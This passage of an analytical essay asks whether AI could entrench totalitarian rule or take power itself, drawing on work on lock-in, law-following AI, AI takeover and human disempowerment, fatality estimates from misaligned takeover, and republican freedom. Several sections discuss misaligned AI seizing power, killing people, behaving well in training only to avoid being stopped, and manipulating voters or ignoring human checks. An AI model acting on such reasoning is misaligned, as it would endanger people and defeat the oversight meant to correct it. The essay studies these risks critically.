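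A regime whose officials could no longer overthrow it might still end in other ways. Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examined how the worst regimes had ended. These regimes, including Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, tried to change human behaviour completely and together killed over 100 million civilians.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, as Caplan noted on the blog Econlib (2005). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. Nobody conquered the Soviet Union or China, but the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Mao's successors let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

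Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are bad at producing successors who believe in them. The founders are usually sincere, but many who join later want the jobs and privileges of party membership, and over time the leadership cares less about remaking human nature and more about staying in charge. News of freer and richer countries weakens belief further. A regime could try to keep its future leaders from learning about the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the technologies to fear most are those that help with succession, and the political change to fear most is a move towards world government, because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind.

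North Korea doesn't fit this theory well. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, even though neighboring South Korea is free and many times richer. The country has fallen far behind economically, as Caplan would predict, but it has nuclear weapons, and no foreign army has tried to take advantage of its weakness. Totalitarian rule may be able to last longer than his main examples suggest, even without AI.

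### Could a regime last for ever?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would solve the problem of succession. They address what would become technically possible, not what anyone is likely to choose.

A regime could begin by storing its goals digitally. Computers can keep many copies of a file and repair any that become corrupted, so the record could survive for as long as something maintained the machines. But a perfect record is not enough, because people can still disagree about what it means. American judges disagree about the meaning of their constitution even though they have the full text written in 1787.

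The regime would therefore need something that could apply its goals to new situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest AI systems that understand what the founders wanted, or even a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, which officials could consult. If a system's views began to drift, officials could replace it with an earlier copy. This part of the argument is weaker, because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. Dictators also contradict themselves. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and was fighting him two years later, so an AI system set up to continue Stalin's policies would have to decide which of them to follow.

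AI systems would also do the work of the regime's officials and police. Systems that all had the same goals would have no reason to plot, and they could check one another for faults. But identical systems can fail in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world in a few hours. People repaired them, and a regime with no capable people left might struggle to recover from a similar failure.

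Finally, a lasting regime would require that nobody outside it be strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues state this as a condition. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument does not establish whether the powers would ever agree to do so, or whether one of them could conquer the rest.

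In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* is far more thorough, but the assumption about rivals is still a large one.

A regime could rule people from birth to death even if quite a few possible causes of its collapse remained. Suppose a dictatorship has a 4% chance of ending in any given year, which gives it an even chance of surviving for 17 years. If AI cut that risk by 90%, to 0.4% a year, the regime would have an even chance of surviving for about 173 years. If AI cut the risk by 99%, the figure would be over 1,700 years. To last for millions of years, a regime would have to eliminate almost every possible cause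 of collapse, including the ones nobody has thought of.

Caplan reported on Econlib (2008) his guess of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate did not require it to be perpetual, so the two estimates differ partly because they are for different outcomes.

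### Rivals, mistakes and wide access

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first and would have needed millions of soldiers to occupy the Soviet Union, when most Americans wanted their soldiers home. This suggests that a big technological lead need not end in domination. The example is less reassuring about AI, because a country with robot soldiers would not need to send people to fight or occupy territory.

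Rivalry between states can prevent one regime from ruling everyone, but it may do little to protect people from their own government, as in North Korea. Rivalry between AI companies could help more with that. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A plotter would then have to corrupt several systems without any of the suppliers finding out. Using several suppliers becomes harder if developing the best AI costs so much that only one or two companies can do it, or if a government merges the companies into a single project for security reasons.

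Totalitarian rulers have also made enormous mistakes, partly because people were afraid to bring them bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser would have no family to threaten, so it might tell the ruler the truth, which could help his regime last longer. But a ruler who punishes bad news might well prefer an adviser trained to please him. Mistakes may eventually bring down such a regime, though its subjects would probably suffer first. Mao, for example, died in office even though his policies had caused a famine.

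Ordinary people could have powerful AI too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, notes that technology has given rebels new tools, such as encrypted messages, and that the balance between rulers and rebels might hold or even shift towards freedom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

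A serious drawback of wide access is that some people would use it to do harm. If a small group could design a pandemic with a publicly available model, voters might demand much more surveillance and much less access. Caplan worries about this kind of response because he thinks turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to something worse.

### Machines that refuse orders

Perhaps AI systems could protect people by refusing unlawful orders, as human helpers can. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break at least the most important laws, whatever their users tell them. Otherwise a leader could have AI "henchmen" that commit crimes for him and can't be deterred by the threat of prison. A law-following system might even be more dependable than a soldier, who can be bribed or coerced by threats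 to his children.

For the soldiers in Seoul, such a design would have been most useful if it treated an order to drag legislators out of parliament as plainly illegal. Other orders are harder to judge. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law is. A system that refused too readily could leave a country undefended. But if it deferred to its commander whenever the law was unclear, a commander could get it to obey an illegal order by having a lawyer argue that the order might be legal.

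The law can also favor the ruler. After President Bukele's majority replaced the judges of El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber, a law-following AI system would presumably have accepted the new judges' rulings. An AI official designed to follow Chinese law might never have released the detainees that Wang Yongzhi released in Xinjiang. O'Keefe's proposal would therefore do more to prevent a sudden coup in a country with decent laws than to protect people whose rulers change the law first.

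The ruler may also be the one who chooses the design. A president who wants an obedient army can specify one, or later order engineers to remove its ability to refuse orders. Forethought proposes making this hard for any one person to do, through outside audits, rules set by the legislature and limits that the supplier enforces by technical means. These measures must be in place before anyone has an army of machines, while the president still depends on people who can refuse. A supplier that enforces limits may also be penalized, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk.

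### Having somewhere else to go

People who cannot remove a ruler can sometimes leave the country. In 2024, about 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth, according to the United Nations. Many more would like to move but lack the money or cannot get a visa.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues for emigration in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. One vote almost never decides an election, but a person who moves gets different laws the day she arrives. Governments also have to compete for the people and businesses that might leave. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its rulers found this so damaging that they built the Berlin Wall.

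Under a single worldwide power, as Somin says, there would be "nowhere else to go". People might still have a choice of employers and shops, but changing jobs would not help a critic, because the ruler could order every employer on earth not to hire that person. By contrast, when American companies closed the accounts of Nicolas Guillou, a judge in The Hague, he could at least look for European companies outside Washington's control.

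If a world government were democratic, people could vote instead of leaving, but Somin argues that it might not stay democratic. He supposes a 1% chance of its becoming a dictatorship in any year and says this adds up to 37% over a century. The correct figure is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), because 37% is the chance that it would remain a democracy throughout. His example therefore supports his argument more strongly than he realised. He also concedes that a world government could let people move more freely between its regions, though this would be little use to anyone fleeing the government itself.

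Leaving one state for another could get harder even if many separate states survived. Rich countries admit many migrants because they want nurses, builders and fruit pickers, and they would have less reason to do so if machines did that work. Refugees already depend on other people's sympathy, and many more would-be migrants might come to depend on it too.

The existence of other countries can help even the billions of people who now have no realistic way of leaving their own. A farmer in Eritrea who cannot get an exit visa may feel that he already lives under the only government in the world. But his cousin abroad can send money, exiles can publish what the government does, and he can hear on a foreign radio station that people elsewhere live differently.

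## Would rule by AI systems differ in kind from rule by states and corporations?

If AI systems held power themselves, people would have no human ruler to bribe, overthrow or outlive. A sceptic can reply that people are already in much the same position, because a state or a large company outlasts everyone who works for it and pursues aims, such as growth or security, that may not belong to any particular person.

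### Corporations as "slow AIs"

Elon Musk once gave the example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it turns the whole world into strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, replied that corporations are already single-minded machines of this kind. According to Salon (2017), he thought Silicon Valley's capitalists had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". That same month another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) explains this to mean that they put one kind of growth ahead of any moral consideration.

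In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that people built states and companies as artificial decision-makers and handed them a great deal of control. He takes seriously Thomas Hobbes's 1651 description of the state as an artificial man with officials for joints. Most people became richer and safer as a result of the handover, but they also had to live with institutions that could fight world wars.

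Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compared AI with markets and bureaucracies in an essay for *The Economist* the same year. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a tax office reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes on a form. Nobody understands the whole of either system, yet people have lived with both for centuries.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out that a corporation can exist indefinitely and accumulate unlimited wealth, which brings political power. Apple replaced Steve Jobs in 1985, took him back in 1997 and replaced him again in 2011, and it kept operating through each change. Companies have also governed people directly. From 1765 the East India Company, which answered to shareholders in London, collected the taxes of Bengal, and it continued to do so through a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed millions.

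People draw opposite conclusions from comparing AI systems with organisations. Some find the comparison alarming because, they argue, if an organisation made entirely of people can have aims that are bad for people, nobody should expect a much cleverer machine to treat people well by default. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests and Purdue Pharma hid how addictive its painkiller was, though most employees of both companies were presumably decent.

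Others find the comparison with corporations reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have nevertheless been a great force for good. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that corporations' record is a reason to doubt the usual case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she should have looked at governments, because the strongest governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments' record, which includes two world wars and a nuclear arms race, is much less comforting.

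The resemblance between companies and AI systems cannot by itself settle whether their rule would differ in kind. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) describes an imaginary person who notices that a fusion power plant would closely resemble a star and concludes that nobody will ever build one. To learn anything about AI from companies, we have to ask what has restrained companies and whether it would also restrain AI systems.

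### What limits an organisation made of people

Hiring more staff lets a company do more work, but it does not help the company react faster. Robert Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies (*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*). The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and broke it up in 1911, and the company could not transform itself in the meantime. AI systems might do years' worth of planning before a government could even file a lawsuit. They would still have to wait for factories and ships, though, so their actions would not speed up as much as their thinking.

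Companies also cannot copy their best people. Apple spent twelve years without Jobs, and Kuipers considers its decision to replace him a mistake. Copies of an AI system that was unusually good at running a company could run every branch at once, given enough computers.

Large groups are very good at work they can divide up. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, whose airliners are far better than any of its engineers could design alone. Groups are much worse at combining their judgement on a question they cannot split into parts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

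Miles illustrates this with a simulation in which everyone in a company suggests a strategy and the company picks the best. Suggestion quality is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best suggestion would then score about 131 on average with ten people, 150 with a hundred, and 165 with a thousand. (Miles gives lower figures, roughly 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10.) Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

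Real companies do worse than this because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but that move more or less won the game. Miles thinks a company of human players would almost certainly have rejected it.

The people in an organisation also have their own interests, which can conflict with the organisation's. Arbital gives the example of a company that could profit from murdering a rival's chief executive. Whoever arranged the murder would risk prison and get only part of the reward, so the company's interest alone would not make it happen. Copies of an AI might have no such conflict, but copies with different instructions could still work against each other, and rival developers will presumably build different systems.

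Staff can also leak, refuse or quit. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Such resistance is often weak and slow. Tobacco companies knew by the early 1960s that smoking caused cancer, but a paralegal didn't leak the thousands of pages showing what one company had known until 1994.

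Employees become much less compliant when they would be among the victims. Arbital describes a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Arbital notes that even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans who might balk at turning people into paperclips.

I think the comparison breaks down most clearly at this point.

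States and companies have always depended on people, so none could have killed everyone and carried on. AI systems with enough robots and power stations might not need people, which would be a difference in kind. Differences in speed, copying and judgement are matters of degree, and companies have been getting faster and bigger for centuries.

A company that replaced all its staff with AI would lose this limit too. To keep the comparison simple, Miles leaves aside companies that use AI, but an existing institution could automate itself until it was hard to tell whether its owners or its AI systems were in charge.

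Companies also face other companies and governments whose people are just as clever. A single AI system might avoid that kind of check if it became far more capable than every rival, though several equally capable systems might restrain one another.

### Would AI systems with power take it from people?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* what would happen to people if AI systems acquired a great deal of power and had goals that included no respect for human flourishing. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

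Bales distinguishes two kinds of power, and AI systems could gain one of them without people losing power. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, one side has it to the other's detriment. Power to do things can grow without anyone else losing out. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and her patients may be able to do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, but showing that people would suffer requires a further argument.

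Bales considers three ways in which people could be worse off:

- Domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people. He concentrates on cases where they actively use it.
- Incapacitation, in which people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a good life.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

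Bales thinks AI systems that controlled armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense. Whether they would also interfere with people is harder to predict.

AI systems might want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off or building a rival. Both reasons apply only to systems in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control people but not so strong that they have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger. Even within the zone, trade might suit AI systems better than force, as it often suits countries. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and might find allies among other AI systems.

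Rulers can still harm people they have no use for, as the Cherokee found when settlers wanted their land. Bales accepts that AI systems with no use for people would have one less reason to avoid harming them. Such systems could also harm people without trying to control them, by taking the land, energy and materials people need.

How much AI systems would take from people would depend on the systems' goals. A system asked to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little. One asked to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, could always use more. Bales calls this second kind of goal "broadly scoped". If powerful AI systems had such goals and pursued them as far as they could, people might lose nearly everything. He considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

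People could be disenfranchised even if they lived well. AI systems might leave the Earth to humans and settle the rest of the galaxy, perhaps because human weapons made the planet too dangerous to seize. People would then govern themselves but have no say in most of what civilisation did.

A sceptic can fairly say that an ordinary person already has no say in the biggest decisions. Bales counts even a human dictator's whims as human influence, so humanity could lose its influence without an Eritrean farmer losing any of his own. But the farmer is protected because the people who make those decisions are human and mostly want humanity to survive. He would lose that protection under AI systems indifferent to people.

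Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have broadly scoped goals. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Nobody has data from which to measure these figures, and they don't include the likelihood of a takeover.

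Greenblatt gives three reasons why AI systems might kill people. First, killing large numbers of people might help them win a conflict or keep power afterwards, and failed attempts to take over could also kill many people. Second, people might die as a side effect of industrial growth, for example if there were so many factories and power plants that the oceans boiled. Third, some systems might want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this last possibility is unlikely.

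The main reason to expect AI systems to spare people is that doing so would require little sacrifice. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. Over the long run, it would use less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach in space. Even slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for AI systems to spare them.

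AI systems without such concern might still spare people as part of a trade. Greenblatt suggests they could one day meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humans alive. He also considers "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Both ideas depend on further guesses about who else exists and what they want.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. It might fail, for instance, if several AI systems were racing one another and none could afford a delay. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After allowing for systems that care a lot about people or do not want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. His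 chances of extinction are as follows:

| Cause | Chance of extinction after an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want people dead | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes, rounded | 25% |

In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Adding 0.75 × 35%, or about 26%, to the 25% gives roughly half.

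Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would care at least a little. One reader who commented on the notes could put that chance no higher than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12% in Greenblatt's calculation would leave only about a 10% chance that a slight motive existed and was enough.

A commenter in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether an AI system that cared slightly about people would devote any resources to them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his money on apples. Similarly, an AI system might like having humans around and still prefer an extra galaxy, since even a billionth of its resources would be a vast amount. Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to make a small sacrifice, and that even people who try to do as much good as possible would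 probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Humans do often behave like this, but it is much less clear that AI systems would.

Another critic argued that an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. People would resist if they saw the oceans heating up, so AI systems would have to either avoid killing them or defeat them completely. Once hospitals, power grids and armies had failed, little would protect the survivors. On average, the critic expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover.

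Even Greenblatt's estimate is worse than the record of any modern government. The Khmer Rouge, probably the deadliest relative to population, killed between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodians. People who survived might not be free either. Greenblatt notes that AI systems that cared only slightly about people might destroy the natural world and keep people in a shelter. Those people would have no court to appeal to, no bargaining power and nowhere else to go.

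### Would a human dictator be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI takeover with one by a person or small group using AI. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, though he calls his argument a rough research note.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, while developers train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors a person. A human who seized the world might also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI system with strange goals might have no wish to make anyone suffer. He adds that a human ruler could make disastrous mistakes that a very capable AI system would avoid, although a ruler who took good advice from AI might avoid them too.

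However, we should compare the people and AI systems that would seize power, rather than the average of each, because most never would. Davidson worries that AI systems' values could vary more widely than people's. Suppose we scored how good their values are, and humans averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below −10 tried to take over, the AI systems that tried would average about −28 and the humans about −15, even though AI systems had better values overall.

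Davidson thinks this overstates the problem. Whether a system seizes power depends heavily on its willingness to break rules, so training could have given it kind aims but failed to stop it from imposing them on everyone. He admits that his optimism relies on how developers trained AI systems when he wrote. He expected future training to use much more automatic scoring of tasks such as programming, which rewards success more than kindness. Developers have since moved a long way in that direction, which weakens his case.

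In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that a capable AI system would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earned rewards and kept it out of trouble. We could then infer little from its kindness about what it would do once nobody could stop it. Another reader thought Davidson was right if giving AI systems good values turns out to be easy, but wrong if it is hard. Davidson replied that the difficulty clearly affects how likely a takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. The reader thought it affects both, which seems right, since failing to control a system's values could make those values worse as well as make a takeover more likely.

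Several readers thought an AI takeover was more likely to end in extinction than a takeover by a human dictator. They argued that almost everything people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if they only want others to cower. A human dictator would therefore probably keep some people alive, and life could improve later as long as people survived. One reader disagreed. He pointed out that past conquerors needed followers, and thought that with AI to replace them, someone like Hitler might kill more than 95% of humanity. He also expected AI companions to become more entertaining than human ones, so a dictator might not want a human audience.

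A human dictator also has to sleep and will eventually die, but another reader doubted that these limits would help much. A ruler with advanced AI could leave it in charge at night, and it might find ways to keep him alive indefinitely.

The choice between a human and an AI dictator may therefore depend on whether one is more afraid of being made to suffer on purpose, which seems more likely under a cruel human, or of human extinction, which seems more likely under an indifferent AI system. Either way, the sceptic can take little comfort from Davidson's argument, since it compares two kinds of absolute power and does not suggest that AI rule would resemble life under today's governments.

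### A good civilisation that people do not run

Some people think it would not necessarily be a disaster if AI systems came to hold most of the power. They argue that if AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, an impartial person should care about those lives too. Parents are glad when their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and humanity might feel the same about a peaceful civilisation of AI systems.

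On this view, the law could keep humans safe and prosperous. Any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, which could easily rob or kill her. She does not live in constant fear because laws and courts protect her. AI systems could keep a similar legal order in which people still owned land and companies and lived off the income.

Critics doubt that the law would restrain AI systems. Chimpanzees could not have written a law to keep humans out of their forests, and humans may be no more able to bind AI systems much cleverer than they are. People can rely on the law today partly because those who enforce it also need its protection. AI systems might want a reliable legal order among themselves, but they could have one without giving humans any rights under it.

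Even if AI systems respected every property right, people's share of the world's wealth could dwindle. If people and AI systems each began with half of it and reinvested all their returns, and people earned 5% a year while AI systems earned 10%, people would own about 9% after 50 years. They would still be more than 11 times as rich as when they started, so their disempowerment would be relative, not absolute, as long as the things they needed had not become 11 times as expensive.

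This hopeful view also depends on AI systems having experiences that matter, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether they do. If they do not, AI systems could fill the galaxy with industry and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bales allows that if AI systems did have moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but adds that this would not make it desirable to create them.

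## Would a well-meaning AI ruler leave people less free than flawed human rulers do?

Suppose an AI system ruled a country well. Incomes rose, hospital queues disappeared, the police stopped arresting the wrong people, and nobody got into trouble for criticising the ruler. Real AI rulers might not be so benevolent, but imagining one that was helps show whether anything would still be wrong. People would face less interference than under most present governments and would have more effective freedom. They could be less free only by Pettit's measure, non-domination.

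### The kindly master

The argument that people under a well-meaning AI ruler would still be unfree goes back to ancient Rome. Pettit told Persuasion that, to the Romans, being unfree meant having a master, and that their example was a slave with a kind and gentle one. Such a slave might spend every day as he liked, but only because his master let him.

Pettit's three conditions for domination apply to an AI ruler in much the same way. If a woman wants to open a bakery, the ruler has the capacity to stop her, since it controls the permits, the banks and the police. It can do so at will, because no court or election can overrule it. How she earns her living is also an important choice, which Pettit counts among the basic liberties. The ruler therefore dominates her even if it quickly approves the bakery and lends her the money for an oven.

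On this view, a ruler's kindness does not make its subjects free, because nobody else can enforce it. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Thomas Simpson (2017) calls this demand for outside control the "Externally Controlled Will Requirement". A master who thinks it wrong to beat his slave might still do it in a temper. Pettit makes an exception for an inner limit that disables the master, as a phobia might. Engineers could try to build a similar limit into an AI ruler, so that it could not consider imprisoning a critic. The ruler would no longer have that power over critics if nobody could undo the limit, but if the engineers could undo it, they would have the power instead.

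Republicans accept some interference. In an example Simpson takes from Pettit, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only with 24 hours' notice. She restricts his choices, but on his terms. A gambler could similarly ask an AI system to block betting sites and lift the block only with a day's notice. A ruler that blocked the sites without being asked would dominate him, even if he was better off for it.

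### How likely is the master to interfere?

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think we can explain what is wrong with having a master without treating unused power as a loss of freedom in itself. On their "pure negative" view, people are unfree to the extent that others stop them, or probably would stop them, from doing things or combinations of things. A slave might be able to insult his master or spend the evening with his family, but he probably cannot do both. Most masters therefore make their slaves much less free even on days when they don't interfere with them.

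But if a master would almost certainly never punish the insult, the slave loses very little freedom on this measure. On Carter and Kramer's view, then, a reliably kind AI ruler would take little freedom from its subjects by holding power it would almost certainly never use against them. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's answer to them is problematic, and asks whether domination limits a person's freedom if she sees it as consistent with her own best interests. Many subjects of a kind AI ruler might well see its rule that way.

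But we would need to know how likely the ruler is to interfere over a whole lifetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human officials seriously interfere with a person once in 50 years on average, and the AI ruler once in 1,000. Over 50 years of adult life, she could expect one such incident under the officials and 0.05 under the AI ruler. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the AI ruler's aims change for the worse, after which it interferes with her every year and nobody can remove it. She could then expect about 1.3 incidents under the AI ruler, more than under the officials.

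Human governments turn bad far more often than one year in a thousand, but people eventually get rid of most of the bad ones. So even someone who cares only about interference has good reason to want a way to remove a kind ruler. Nobody has evidence that an AI system's aims would stay the same for 50 years while it ran a country.

### Does everyone have a master already?

Simpson argues that if unused power makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. One is hostile and the other two refuse to join in, so the slave clearly depends on those two. If the hostile master becomes kind too, the slave is safer, but he still does what he likes only because the masters let him, and it still makes sense to flatter them.

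Simpson then describes a young Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. He has a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. If the whole village has stopped believing in caste, he can draw water without thinking about danger, but only his neighbours' change of mind protects him. Everyone, including presidents and generals, lives among people who could combine against them. Citizens strong enough to overthrow a bad government are also strong enough to crush any individual among them.

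If everyone is already dominated, an AI ruler would not introduce domination to a free people, which helps the sceptic. Pettit replies by distinguishing between someone who has power over you and the possibility that someone might acquire it. Drivers cooperate by following the rules of the road, but this does not give them a plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, voters have a procedure for removing a government but none for persecuting a particular baker. An AI ruler would already be a single agent with the means to persecute the baker.

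Pettit's reply works better for a large electorate than for a mob, because a mob can act with little planning. He accepts that a café full of hostile racists dominates a customer if each of them knows the others would back him up. So some of the domination Simpson describes is real, and republicans who object to an AI ruler need to say how much worse its domination would be.

One measure of this is how many people would have to turn against someone before she came to harm. Suppose each of Simpson's masters has a 10% chance of turning hostile in a given year, independently of the others. A slave with one master faces a 10% risk. If it takes two masters out of three to harm him, the risk is 2.8%, and if it takes all three, it is 0.1%. Divided powers protect a government's critics in the same way, whereas critics of an AI ruler would be in danger if that one ruler turned hostile. Running many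 copies of it would add little protection if they all turned hostile together.

Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue, because institutions alone cannot secure it. A defender of AI rule could ask why we should not rely on a machine's virtue too. Relying on an AI ruler's virtue is riskier than relying on a neighbour's, because a neighbour who turns nasty can do only so much damage and the other neighbours may stop him.

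### Would anyone be looking down on them?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), doubts that domination explains what people dislike about having a master. He thinks they object to being another person's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior to someone in this sense, which includes the officials who run a state but not the state itself.

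On Kolodny's view, an AI ruler would not make anyone the inferior of another person if no human directed it and everyone had equally little influence over it, so his main complaint against human government might not apply. He accepts that people may also object to being under an "alien" power, but he finds this less troubling. His main complaint would apply again if a few engineers or officials could tell the AI ruler what to do, so he has more reason to worry about a small group using AI than about AI systems ruling by themselves.

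Pettit thinks Kolodny gives goodwill too much credit. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald would no longer make Nora his inferior if he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power. Yet Nora would still have good reason to want the law changed, since Torvald might not always feel this way. The subjects of a well-meaning AI ruler would have the same reason to want a constitution.

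### AI as a parent

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered how people might live once AI had made their work uneconomic. One possibility he raised was an economy in which AI systems gave resources to humans based on what they judged "makes sense to reward in humans". He expected this judgement to derive ultimately from human values, but stressed that he was very unsure about all of it.

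In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, objects to this passage of Amodei's. He compares such AI systems to parents who meet their children's material needs and decide what to reward or punish, which he thinks is close to a benevolent dictatorship. Amodei was not proposing that AI systems govern, and the resources he had in mind were enormous. But a system that decides everyone's income would have much of a ruler's power. A person who wanted to spend her life on something it considered pointless would have to persuade it or go without an income.

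Barak argues that no single party, whether a government, a company or an AI system, should have a monopoly on intelligence. In his view, the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than its presidents' virtue, and a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process. He also distrusts the argument that AI is too dangerous to leave in many hands. He notes that Soviet spies did operate in America during the McCarthy era, but Americans later decided that hunting them had restricted freedom too much.

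He is less clear about how to keep power spread out. The Californian hobbyists he admires could fight IBM's dominance in the 1970s because computers were getting small and cheap, but he concedes that the best AI keeps getting bigger and more expensive. He says people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency for autonomy, which is true, but rivals who don't may get ahead.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill also objected that even a perfectly good despot would make his people passive, because they would have no reason to think about public questions they could not affect. Parents usually try to prepare their children to manage without them, but an AI ruler that did everything well might leave people less and less able to take over if it failed.

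### Could people keep control of it?

Pettit thinks that a state can govern people without dominating them if they share control over it equally enough. If the government builds a prison near someone's house, she should have good reason to think this was tough luck rather than ill will towards her. An AI system might meet this standard better than a mayor with enemies. Sparks and Jayaram, who defend government by algorithm, also argue that it leaves less to officials' discretion and that hunger, pride or a bad mood cannot sway it. But they set conditions, which Hamilton quotes: the people's representatives should introduce the system, and citizens should be able to appeal its decisions to a human or another automated system.

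Citizens could vote every few years on whether to keep the AI ruler, and human judges could overturn its decisions. But if the AI controlled the machines that counted the votes and enforced the judgments, these checks would work only as long as it chose to obey them. The votes would also be a real check only if the AI didn't manipulate voters.

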